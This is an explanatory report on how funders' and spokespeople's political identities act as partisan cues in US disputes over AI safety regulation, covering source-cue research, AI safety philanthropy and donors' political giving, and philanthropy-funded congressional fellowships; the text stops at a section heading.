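# Donor and messenger identity as a partisan signal for AI safety

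## How does a funder or speaker become a partisan signal?

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including catastrophic misuse and the loss of human control over AI systems. In the United States, opponents of AI regulation often respond to the people who do this work by describing its funders and spokespeople as aligned with the Democrats. Political scientists call information about a speaker or funder a source cue, because people use it to judge the message. A party cue is a source cue that shows which party or party leaders support or oppose something.

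On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems for federal testing before release. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the bill in a press release, MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. ARI has received money from a philanthropic funder whose main donors critics describe as Democrats. A Republican voter could therefore have heard the case for the same testing rule from a senator in their own party or from a group associated with Democratic donors.

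The two recommendations also sounded alike. Brad Carson, ARI's president, spoke of national security, families and the workforce. Hawley, in a statement on Capitol Releases, spoke of national security, civil liberties and labour protections. Both were praising a Department of Energy programme that would keep a model off the market until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). If the voter reacts differently to Hawley and to ARI, the text of the rule cannot explain it. A partisan frame builds on that difference by presenting AI safety as one party's project, so that supporting a testing rule looks like taking that party's side.

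### Organisations and terms in the dispute

ARI is a 501(c)(4), a US nonprofit that may engage in politics and generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly. It still lists Coefficient Giving and Omidyar Network among its supporters in *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, where it also calls itself bipartisan and says it takes no money from for-profit corporations. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site. One Open Philanthropy grant page, *Americans for Responsible Innovation general support*, records $3 million for ARI over two years.

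Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Its main causes include reducing AI risk, fighting global poverty and improving the treatment of farmed animals. Many in the Trump administration think the movement feeds exaggerated fears about AI, according to an AFP explainer in The Standard.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. It must report its donors, so its backers are usually easier to trace than those of a 501(c)(4). Federal preemption here means replacing state AI laws with a single federal rule or with none. Senate negotiators were discussing a version of it in September 2026, and part of their draft would block states from enforcing their own laws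 on certain risks from AI models, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

### Why people judge the source

Most voters and many legislators cannot tell whether a government test would catch a model that behaves well during the test and badly afterwards, but they can form a view of the person who claims to know.

Judging a policy by who backs it is often sensible. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed California voters who faced five complicated ballot initiatives on insurance reform. Badly informed voters who had access to certain widely available shortcuts voted much as relatively well-informed voters did. For instance, a voter who didn't understand how regulators set premiums could still ask which measures the insurance companies backed. But this method depends on reading the source correctly. An insurer's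 stake in insurance law is much easier to see than a philanthropist's stake in AI testing.

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that people resist messages that conflict with their political leanings only when they have the contextual information to notice the conflict. A technical argument for testing AI models contains little that would alert a Republican reader to a conflict. He gets that context if someone tells him that Democratic donors are funding the argument. A funder's politics therefore becomes a party cue only when someone draws the connection and the audience hears it.

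### Competence, interests and loyalty

A source's usefulness depends on its knowledge and its incentives, and above all on how the listener perceives them; so runs the argument of Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, as study notes on adambrown.info summarise it. Park and Squintani (2024) likewise treat an adviser's competence and political alignment as separate qualities in their model, and a leader may have to give up some of one to get the other. In the AI dispute it helps to divide matters more finely. On learning who pays ARI, a listener might draw any of these inferences:

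- Competence: the group does, or does not, understand the technology.
- Interests: someone behind the group stands to gain from the rule.
- Group loyalty: the group belongs to my side, or to the other one.

Only the inference about loyalty is partisan, meaning that it pushes Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. Proof that a group misunderstands AI, or that it will profit from the bill it recommends, should lower its standing with everyone. By contrast, Coppock (2025), in *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, concludes from a reanalysis of experiments that a party label raises support among that party's followers and lowers it among the other party's.

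A backer can have an obvious commercial interest in a bill without making it a partisan issue, as a 2019 Idaho law shows. The law opened the algorithms that courts use for pretrial risk assessment to public inspection. Those algorithms threatened the bail insurance business because they help courts release defendants without bail, and the head of the American Bail Coalition, the insurers' trade body, played a central part in drafting and amending the bill. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) report in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously.

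The distinction also determines which replies are useful. A group can answer doubts about its competence with better evidence. ARI's refusal of corporate money addresses suspicion about commercial interests, but not the loyalty charge, which concerns the philanthropists who fund it instead.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much a change of source can matter. Suppose that a listener thinks it equally likely that a bill is good or bad for him, so that his starting belief is 0.5. A source then endorses the bill. His new belief that it is good is

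P(good | endorsed) = P(endorsed | good) × P(good) ÷ [P(endorsed | good) × P(good) + P(endorsed | bad) × P(bad)].

Suppose a listener thinks a bill is equally likely to be good or bad, and expects a source to endorse good bills with probability 0.9 and bad ones with probability 0.3. If the source endorses the bill, his belief that it is good rises from 0.5 to (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Now he learns that a donor to the opposing party funds the source. He still expects it to endorse good bills with probability 0.9, but he now expects it to endorse bad ones with probability 0.8. The denominator grows to 0.85, and his belief falls to 0.53. The endorsement now raises his belief by only 0.03 instead of 0.25, although the bill is the same.

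A source he expected to object endorses good bills with probability 0.6 and bad ones with probability only 0.1, so its support raises his estimate that the bill is good to 0.30 ÷ 0.35, or 0.86. The last column below repeats the calculation for a sceptic who starts at 0.2.

| Source | Endorses a good bill | Endorses a bad bill | Belief after endorsement, starting at 0.5 | Belief after endorsement, starting at 0.2 |
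|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group with no known party tie | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| The group, once he learns of an opposing-party funder | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Source expected to object | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

These probabilities are invented, but the pattern depends on the ratio between the two endorsement rates, not on the exact values. That ratio is 3 for the group with no party tie, about 1.1 for the same group after the news of its funder, and 6 for the expected objector. Adding the endorsement of the group with the opposing-party funder to the expected objector's moves an undecided listener only from 0.86 to 0.87, assuming the two reached their views independently. If the listener discovers that the objector takes money from the same donor, he may count the two as a single weak endorsement.

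Refusals can also be informative. Suppose the group with the opposing-party funder, which he thinks endorses almost any bill of this kind, declines to support one. His belief falls from 0.5 to 0.33, a much larger change than the group's endorsement could produce.

### Endorsement against interest

An endorsement against interest is support for a policy from a source expected to oppose it. The theory goes back to *The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985), which examined how a rational decision maker should use imperfect advice. It concluded that, under certain reasonable circumstances, a rational person should consult sources that share his own leaning. For example, if the sceptic in the table will back a bill only when his belief passes 0.5, the expected objector is the only source in the table whose endorsement can change his vote. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998)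 applied Calvert's model to foreign policy and concluded that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser gives a leader a warning that a neutral adviser cannot.

Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, tested the idea on newspaper endorsements in the presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. In their model, readers know where the candidates stand but not which is the better candidate. A newspaper receives a noisy reading of the Democrat's relative quality and endorses him only if the reading clears a threshold *p*, which is higher the further right the paper leans. A reader who sees the endorsement raises his estimate of the Democrat's quality by

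κ × φ(*p*) ÷ [1 − Φ(*p*)].

Here φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. κ is larger when the reader began more uncertain and when the paper has better information. The fraction grows with *p*, so a Democrat gains more from a right-leaning paper than from a left-leaning one.

Nieman Lab's *Newspaper endorsements need to surprise to influence* (2008) reports that the economists put the chance of *The New York Times* endorsing George W. Bush in 2000 at 10 percent, and the chance of *The Dallas Morning News* endorsing Al Gore at 17 percent. In their model, a reader's possible revisions, weighted by likelihood, must average zero. A *Times* endorsement of Bush would therefore have moved readers nine times as far as its endorsement of Gore (90 to 10), and a *Morning News* endorsement of Gore nearly five times as far as its endorsement of Bush (83 to 17).

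Actual readers moved slightly in that direction. Knight and Chiang compared readers' voting intentions before and after their newspaper's endorsement, using daily surveys of 32,014 people. Expected endorsements changed less than 1 percent of preferences and surprising ones up to 3 percent, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect election, study shows* (2008). This is decent evidence that people discount a source for its leaning. But the model depends on readers knowing that leaning, which they probably do for a newspaper they read every day but not for a nonprofit they have never heard of.

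Hawley only partly fits the pattern of the unexpected endorser. He is a Republican asking for regulation, but he has criticised large technology companies for years, so a Republican who follows the news would be less surprised by him than by a colleague with no such record.

The surprise also disappears if the listener doubts that the endorser will lose anything. In September 2026, after leaders of several AI companies had called for a slower pace of development, President Trump asked in a Truth Social post when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them (linked in Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On the Bayesian account, such a request from industry leaders is strong evidence for the regulation, but Trump went on to call the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. A listener who suspects a hidden gain will assume that the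 companies would endorse bad rules as readily as good ones, so he learns almost nothing from their support.

Disagreement over values also limits how much a messenger who breaks with their party can persuade. Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, show that when politicians know more than voters do, a governing party can under some conditions gain votes by proposing a policy that is out of character for it. Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, distinguish issues that depend on information, on which everyone could in principle agree, from issues that depend on values, on which they could not. The dispute over AI testing involves both. A Republican senator's alarm is evidence about whether advanced models are dangerous, which is a matter of information, but whether Washington should have the power to hold back a product is largely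 a matter of values. A conservative who believes Hawley's warning can still vote against federal licensing on principle. When Jacobson and colleagues surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, 67 percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans preferred formal government regulation of AI to softer forms of oversight.

### Loyalty without inference

In all of these models, people use the source to judge whether a policy is good, but they may instead oppose a bill simply because the other party wants it. Trump's post partly appealed to this motive. He listed the fear of an AI takeover alongside the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, which linked the fear to his opponents without making any claim about how well a testing programme would work.

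Inference and loyalty are hard to tell apart from outside, because both predict that Hawley will persuade more Republicans than ARI does. They predict different reactions from Democrats. If people are persuaded by the surprise of a Republican senator wanting AI regulation, Democrats who hear about it should also think better of the bill, but if the party label persuades, they should think worse of it. Inference, unlike loyalty, also predicts that people will rely less on the source as they learn about the bill, because they were using the source as a substitute for knowledge. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports experiments in which policy information weakened party cues, although effortful thinking alone did not. Both processes are probably at work, in proportions that vary with the issue and the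 audience.

### Voters, legislators, officials and journalists

Few voters are likely to know who funds ARI, and a cue can't affect people who don't receive it. Hawley's party is easier to learn, because American political reporting routinely identifies members of Congress by party and state, as Solender's article does. Reporters choose whether to mention an advocacy group's funders. Attacks on donors may therefore be aimed partly at journalists, because once a phrase about a group's funding becomes a standard description, reporters attach it to every later quotation from the group.

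Legislators hear testimony directly from the groups and know more about who they are. Jacobson and colleagues asked state legislators to rank seven kinds of source by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. On ethical and social questions about AI, both parties ranked academics second on average.

Two Colorado bills are consistent with this. In 2021, twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups testified for a bill on AI in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations were among the witnesses who opposed it or asked for radical changes, and no academics testified. The vote followed party lines. In 2022, six academics supported a bill to limit facial recognition, and some Republicans voted for it. But the bills also differed in other ways. The second concerned police and schools, and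 the developers who opposed it had little lobbying experience. The survey is also limited, because it drew only 129 replies from 7,355 invitations and predates the current fights over AI. Still, there is little other direct evidence on whom lawmakers say they listen to about AI.

Executive officials are an even smaller audience, and a single one can be decisive. Reuters reported in September 2026 that even a bill that passed Congress was unlikely to become law, because Trump had suggested he would not sign new rules for AI. If the president and his advisers see AI safety as the other side's cause, it hardly matters that few voters have heard of Coefficient Giving.

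Small numbers also matter in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes, which requires support from both parties when the chamber is closely divided. Even if a senator's voters don't care about a donor's name, he may worry that a primary opponent will bring it up or that colleagues will see his vote as a favour to the other party. For a bill like Hawley and Blumenthal's, which went first to the Senate Commerce Committee, a funder's reputation among a few dozen members and their staff could decide the outcome before that reputation showed up in any poll.

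## Who funds AI safety work, and which party do the funders support?

Most of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz is also among the largest donors to Democratic presidential campaigns. The claim that AI safety funding is partisan therefore has a factual basis, but whether it holds for the rest of the field depends on who the other funders are and what the grants support.

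### The funders and what they pay for

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August 2026.

The largest grants it names there are for research. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Its staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which measures AI progress.

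Coefficient also funds policy work, which its description of these totals leaves out. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, got $11.5 million over two years, nearly four times ARI's $3 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. Coefficient has also paid for fellows who work in Congress and federal agencies.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a directory on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Coefficient alongside other funders. Many of its figures are estimates, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

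| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Funder that relies mainly on Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn's grant programme | $35 million | $20–40 million |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
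| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |

Including a few smaller funds, the 2025 figures total about $550 million, roughly 70 percent of it from Coefficient. The bulletin's figure for Coefficient is about $50 million higher than Coefficient's own. That higher figure covers all public grants from two of Coefficient's funds, so policy grants may explain part of the gap.

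Tallinn, who helped create Skype, has priorities that relate more closely to regulation than most of Coefficient's research grants do. His priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development, off-switches, and beneficial uses of AI such as health care.

The bulletin omits the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit that published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Tallinn co-founded FLI. Elon Musk had funded it before Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum cryptocurrency platform, gave it a very large cryptocurrency donation in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund made grants in 2022, until his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed that November.

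The next large source of money is likely to be the staff of AI companies. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) estimates that if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, their employees' charitable pledges could be worth well over $100 billion, and much of that could pass through Coefficient and Longview. The article is hostile to effective altruism, and its estimate depends on future share prices. Coefficient is preparing for such an influx of donations but says its size and timing are unclear.

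Some of the money reaches the public through journalism and video. Tarbell pays reporters to cover AI inside newsrooms such as NBC News and Bloomberg. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile commentary, traces a significant part of Tarbell's funding to Coefficient. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), donors focused on persuading elite institutions for about a decade, but advocates have begun to pay for social video. The advocacy group ControlAI sponsored an episode of the YouTube programme SciShow that drew 1.8 million views.

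### The donors' political gifts

Moskovitz makes his campaign donations personally, separately from Coefficient's grants. US charities may not support candidates, so a charity cannot legally spend a grant on a candidate's campaign.

Dustin Moskovitz became a major political donor in September 2016, when he pledged $20 million to help Hillary Clinton and other Democrats. He hoped to show Republicans that a campaign "built on fear and hostility" would provoke a response, according to AFP's *Facebook co-founder gives $20mn to Clinton, Democrats* (2016). Democratic officials feared that he would stop giving once Donald Trump was no longer a threat, according to a Politico report cited in The Forward's *Facebook Co-Founder Dustin Moskovitz Gives $35M to Hillary Clinton and Demcrats*, but he kept giving as Trump continued to run for office.

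Sources differ on how much Dustin Moskovitz has given to political causes. For 2016, The Forward reports $35 million, while InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog, lists about $18.5 million from Moskovitz and $7.9 million from his wife, Cari Tuna. For 2020, Wikipedia's article on Moskovitz lists $24 million for Joe Biden, but about $45 million under the name of his software company, Asana, nearly all of it from the couple. For 2024, it lists $10 million for Kamala Harris and a further $38 million under Asana's name. Lucas (2026), in *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, cites a Financial Times figure of $38 million to Future Forward, a super PAC that supported Harris.

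Nobody disputes that the funders favor Democrats. Capital Research Center, the conservative group that runs InfluenceWatch, had counted more than $74 million for Democratic-aligned committees by 2022. If the $48 million for 2024 is right, the total is about $122 million. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by Bull Moose Project, a conservative group that opposes the AI safety network, gives a similar figure of $135 million, all of it to Democrats.

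Fortune (2024) found in federal election records that technology leaders tend to spread their donations across the parties, so Moskovitz's consistency makes him easy to label. The size of his donations is less unusual. Newser's *The Top 10 Donors in the 2024 Election* reports that only he and Michael Bloomberg were solidly Democratic among the ten largest donors ranked by OpenSecrets. Musk gave Republicans more than $290 million in that cycle, over twice Bull Moose's total for Moskovitz across all years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy found that 44 of the 100 largest political donors up to August 2024 were also major charitable donors. Together they had given $104 million more to the Republican side than to the Democratic.

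It is harder to tell which party Bankman-Fried supported. He gave about $40 million in the 2022 election cycle, and almost all of the disclosed part went to Democrats. After FTX collapsed, he told the interviewer Tiffany Fong that he had given about as much to Republicans, through channels that hid his name, because he expected reporters to be hostile. Public records cannot confirm an equal split. But Ryan Salame, an FTX executive, gave Republicans more than $20 million in the same cycle and later pleaded guilty to a campaign-finance conspiracy. If Bankman-Fried's claim was even roughly true, he was known as a Democratic donor partly because he disclosed his donations to Democrats and hid those to Republicans.

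Tallinn is Estonian and Buterin is Canadian, and US law bars foreign nationals from contributing to elections unless they are permanent residents. Neither has a record of party giving comparable to Moskovitz's. Anthropic staff have given through groups that support AI safety candidates in both parties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the bipartisan Public First PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). A few employees of Anthropic and Adobe each gave between $1,000 and $100,000 to a related committee that backs Republicans, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

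Opponents sometimes add charitable grants and political donations together. The Bull Moose report lists $5.9 billion in spending by the network so far, including $3.9 billion in Coefficient grants, and separately lists $611 million in political donations, 99.8 percent of them to Democrats. Bull Moose Project's press release described the whole sum as $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". Coefficient also funds global health and farm animal welfare. By early 2025, only about $336 million of the roughly $2.8 billion it had given since 2017 had gone to AI safety, according to a LessWrong overview quoted by Longterm Wiki.

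Even the $611 million covers more than AI safety donors, and Moskovitz accounts for about 22 percent of it. The report's "funder class" also includes Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and early backer of OpenAI, and Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder who sits on Anthropic's board. Bull Moose itself shares an address and has financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees, according to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*.

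### Effective altruists' politics and grants to the right

The wider effective altruism movement leans heavily left. In the *EA Survey 2022*, which 3,567 people completed, 76.6 percent placed themselves on the left and 2.9 percent on the right. By 2024, 70 percent were on the left and 4.5 percent on the right, with most of the rest in the centre or libertarian. The respondents were volunteers, many of them outside the United States. Nobody knows how well they represent effective altruists as a whole, but a margin that wide is hard to attribute to sampling.

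The donors' preferences have affected at least some grants. Luke Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum shortly before Republicans took control of Washington in January 2025, he confirmed that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He said that the boundaries were fuzzy and that his team regularly recommended such projects to other donors. He also said that millions of dollars were available but promising projects were scarce.

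A critic in the same discussion doubted that this made up for the refusal. He estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95 percent of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, and argued that its reluctance discouraged people from founding conservative groups. Muehlhauser rejected the 95 percent figure, particularly for AI policy. But the critic has a point about incentives, because a founder who expects the largest funder to decline may never apply, and the funder then sees few promising conservative projects.

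Coefficient does fund some groups on the right. Lucas reports in The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, that Coefficient has made two grants totalling $976,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology think tank in a network of conservative and libertarian groups. FAI also receives money from conservative foundations such as Bradley and Sarah Scaife, and its president says that no funder provides more than 10 percent of its revenue. Coefficient might cite its grants as evidence of balance, but Lucas treated them as evidence of Democratic influence over a conservative think tank, listing them among the "left-leaning cash" behind groups that advise Anthropic on elections.

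### The "$1 billion" figure

In November 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on $1 billion from what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". "Doomer" is a hostile label for people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI.

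In Techdirt's *2023*, Weiss-Blatt counted half a billion dollars from effective-altruist funders since 2014, using the funders' websites and public lists of grants. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest from Tallinn's fund, the FTX Future Fund and the smaller Long-Term Future Fund. A second tally reached $883 million. She then wrote on X that neither tally included FLI's $665 million, in a post preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*. With that added, she put the totals at about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, or "over $1 Billion".

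Neither tally reaches a billion without FLI, which accounts for 57 percent of the smaller combined total and 43 percent of the larger. Most of FLI's money came from a single gift from Buterin. An organisation can take many years to spend a gift that large, so the billion measures what groups have received and is a poor measure of what they have spent on influencing the public.

The total also includes technical research. Weiss-Blatt counted funding for "reducing risks from advanced AI", which covers alignment research, and her map includes university laboratories. Her sum treats a grant for a student to study how a neural network stores information the same as a grant for a publicity campaign. Sacks called the funding "propaganda money", but that description fits only the publicity campaign, and the tallies have no separate figure for publicity.

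Sacks argued that the money had changed opinion, citing a survey in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent in the United States. The two countries differ in too many ways for the survey to show what caused the gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses. Weiss-Blatt had deliberately left out grants on fairness and the labour market, so the money she counted went mostly to other concerns.

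Weiss-Blatt and Adelstein also disagree about how coordinated the network is. She calls it "top down", while he calls it fragmented. Some of her evidence of dependence is strong. For example, she reports that Open Philanthropy supplied more than 90 percent of the Center for AI Safety's funds, and the Center organised the 2023 statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But FLI, which organised the pause letter, had different main donors, and Open Philanthropy funded alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose training runs the letter sought to pause.

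Evidence of coordination would be something like instructions from funders or jointly planned campaigns. A common donor and a shared vocabulary don't establish either. Groups that depend on one donor may still be cautious without instructions. The critic who replied to Muehlhauser guessed that a group could lose its chance of a grant by publicly criticising Moskovitz or Good Ventures. This is plausible in a field where one funder provides most of the money.

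Disputing the $1 billion figure will soon be pointless, because Coefficient alone expects to commit more than that in 2026. The bulletin's estimates for all funders add up to about $1.8 billion for the year.

### Comparison with industry spending

Lobbying totals for the same years are hard to compare. Companies must disclose their total spending on federal lobbying and the subjects they raise, but not how much they spend on each subject. It is therefore impossible to calculate reliably from Google's or Microsoft's filings since 2014 how much either company spent on lobbying about AI.

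Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that opposes strict AI regulation, claims to have raised more than $125 million in 2025, but its federal filings show only a little over $50 million, according to Sludge's *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (2026). OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have each given it $12.5 million. On the other side, Public First Action announced that it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to a news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

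The amount Leading the Future says it raised in one year is a quarter of the total in Weiss-Blatt's first tally, which covered about ten years. The philanthropic total is still much larger, as Sacks's side can fairly answer, but much of it paid for research, while Leading the Future raised its money to influence politics. Its advocacy group, Build American AI, launched a $10 million campaign for a uniform national AI policy, and a marketing agency working for the group offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video, according to reports that Pixel Envy quotes.

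### Donors, grantees and policies

The label "Democratic-aligned" is accurate for Moskovitz and Tuna, who provide most of the money for AI safety work. On the available evidence, it does not fit Tallinn or Buterin, and it is wrong for Musk.

If people who work in AI safety resemble the effective altruists in the survey, "left-leaning" would be a safer description of many of the people at grantee organizations, but it is a poor guide to what they produce. A laboratory that tests models for deceptive behavior has no obvious party position, and FAI is a conservative think tank by membership and by much of its funding. Good Ventures' reluctance to fund some conservative advocacy is the best evidence that the donors' politics have shaped the range of groups, though it concerns policy work rather than research.

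The partisan label fits the policies least well, because a donor's party is a poor guide to his position on AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was once a registered Democrat who gave six-figure sums to support Biden's 2020 campaign, as Massoglia recounts for the Brennan Center, and his colleague Brockman now helps fund the campaign against strict regulation. The Bull Moose report itself criticises the network for promoting versions of a California AI safety law in Utah, Nebraska, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee. Republicans govern all five states, so those bills can pass only with Republican votes. The proposals would increase government oversight, which Democratic state legislators favoured far more than Republican ones in Jacobson and colleagues' survey. A conservative can object to them for that reason without knowing who the donors are.

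## What do philanthropy-funded policy fellows do in Washington, and why are they attacked?

Some of Coefficient Giving's money pays people who work inside Congress. It reaches them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit that recruits specialists in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies and pays their salaries while they work for a senator, a committee, a federal agency or a think tank. A fellow in a Senate office is much easier to portray as political influence than a research grant is, and critics have attacked Horizon's fellows since 2023.

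### A Horizon placement, step by step

Horizon picks the fellows itself. Its call for 2027, reprinted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), lists written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Applicants should know their technology but need no policy experience. From January to March, fellows train part-time and remotely, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. They then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy.

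Each fellow looks for a host in April and May. The fellow decides where to apply, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps the fellow prepare for interviews. Most fellows get several offers. Past hosts include the Senate Commerce Committee, the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the State Department and FAI, the conservative think tank. Junior fellows can work only at think tanks.

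Placements usually start in summer. The host directs all the fellow's work, and Horizon pays the fellow. The base salary is $130,000 for an ordinary fellow, $78,000 for a junior one and at least $190,000 for a senior one, plus $17,000 towards benefits. A fellow can stay for up to two years.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits cover fellows' salaries, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Brendan Bordelon's October 2023 investigation for Politico. There is more disagreement about what fellows may work on. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should stay off any issue on which their funder has specific policy interests. Under that standard, a Horizon fellow could do almost no work on AI bills.

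Horizon screens its donors instead. Its executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that it refuses money from anyone who seems to want particular policy outcomes from the fellowship. Other programmes restrict the fellows. Health Policy Fellows, which also places people in Congress, requires fellows to withdraw from board positions and stop work on research grants before their assignments begin. Neither rule addresses Stretton's objection that a fellow's tasks match the funder's interests.

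Horizon says more than 90 percent of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. It regards these placements as the purpose of the programme, but for a critic they make matters worse, since the donor's money can shape an office's staff long after the donor stops paying.

### Horizon's money

Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, incubated the fellowship in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first class. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Horizon named the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation among its other supporters.

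Horizon has grown considerably since then. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of that, or 39 percent. Another 46 percent came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage donor-advised funds, accounts whose holders recommend grants and can usually stay anonymous. Moskovitz and Tuna's share could therefore be well above 39 percent, but the filings don't show whether it is. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked him what portion of Horizon's funding still came from its first donor.

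### Older fellowships

Outside groups commonly fund congressional staff. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has funded science fellows in government for about fifty years and placed more than 270 of them in 2023, according to *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023). It also coordinates a congressional fellowship program that includes some 25 to 30 scientific and engineering societies, according to IEEE-USA, one of the sponsors. TechCongress, which a former congressional aide founded in 2015, had sent nearly 100 technologists to Capitol Hill by late 2023.

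| Programme | Who pays | Fellows' subject |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Good Ventures and other philanthropic donors | AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies |
| TechCongress (2023) | Philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford foundations, no companies | Technology in general |
| AAAS, main programme (2023) | Mostly the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits | Science and engineering |
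| AAAS, AI group (2023) | About 35 percent from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia | AI |

Horizon is unusual because it focuses on a narrow subject and its main donor has well-known views on that subject. TechCongress deliberately avoids this combination. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that an applicant who wants to work only on AI is "a red flag".

The AAAS group of six AI fellows had more direct ties to industry than Horizon did. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI, proposed the group to the head of AAAS over dinner and helped raise the money from the companies. AAAS said none of the companies could choose the fellows or the offices where they worked. Horizon gave the project $150,000. Two senators, Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, took fellows from both programmes.

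### Politico's case in 2023

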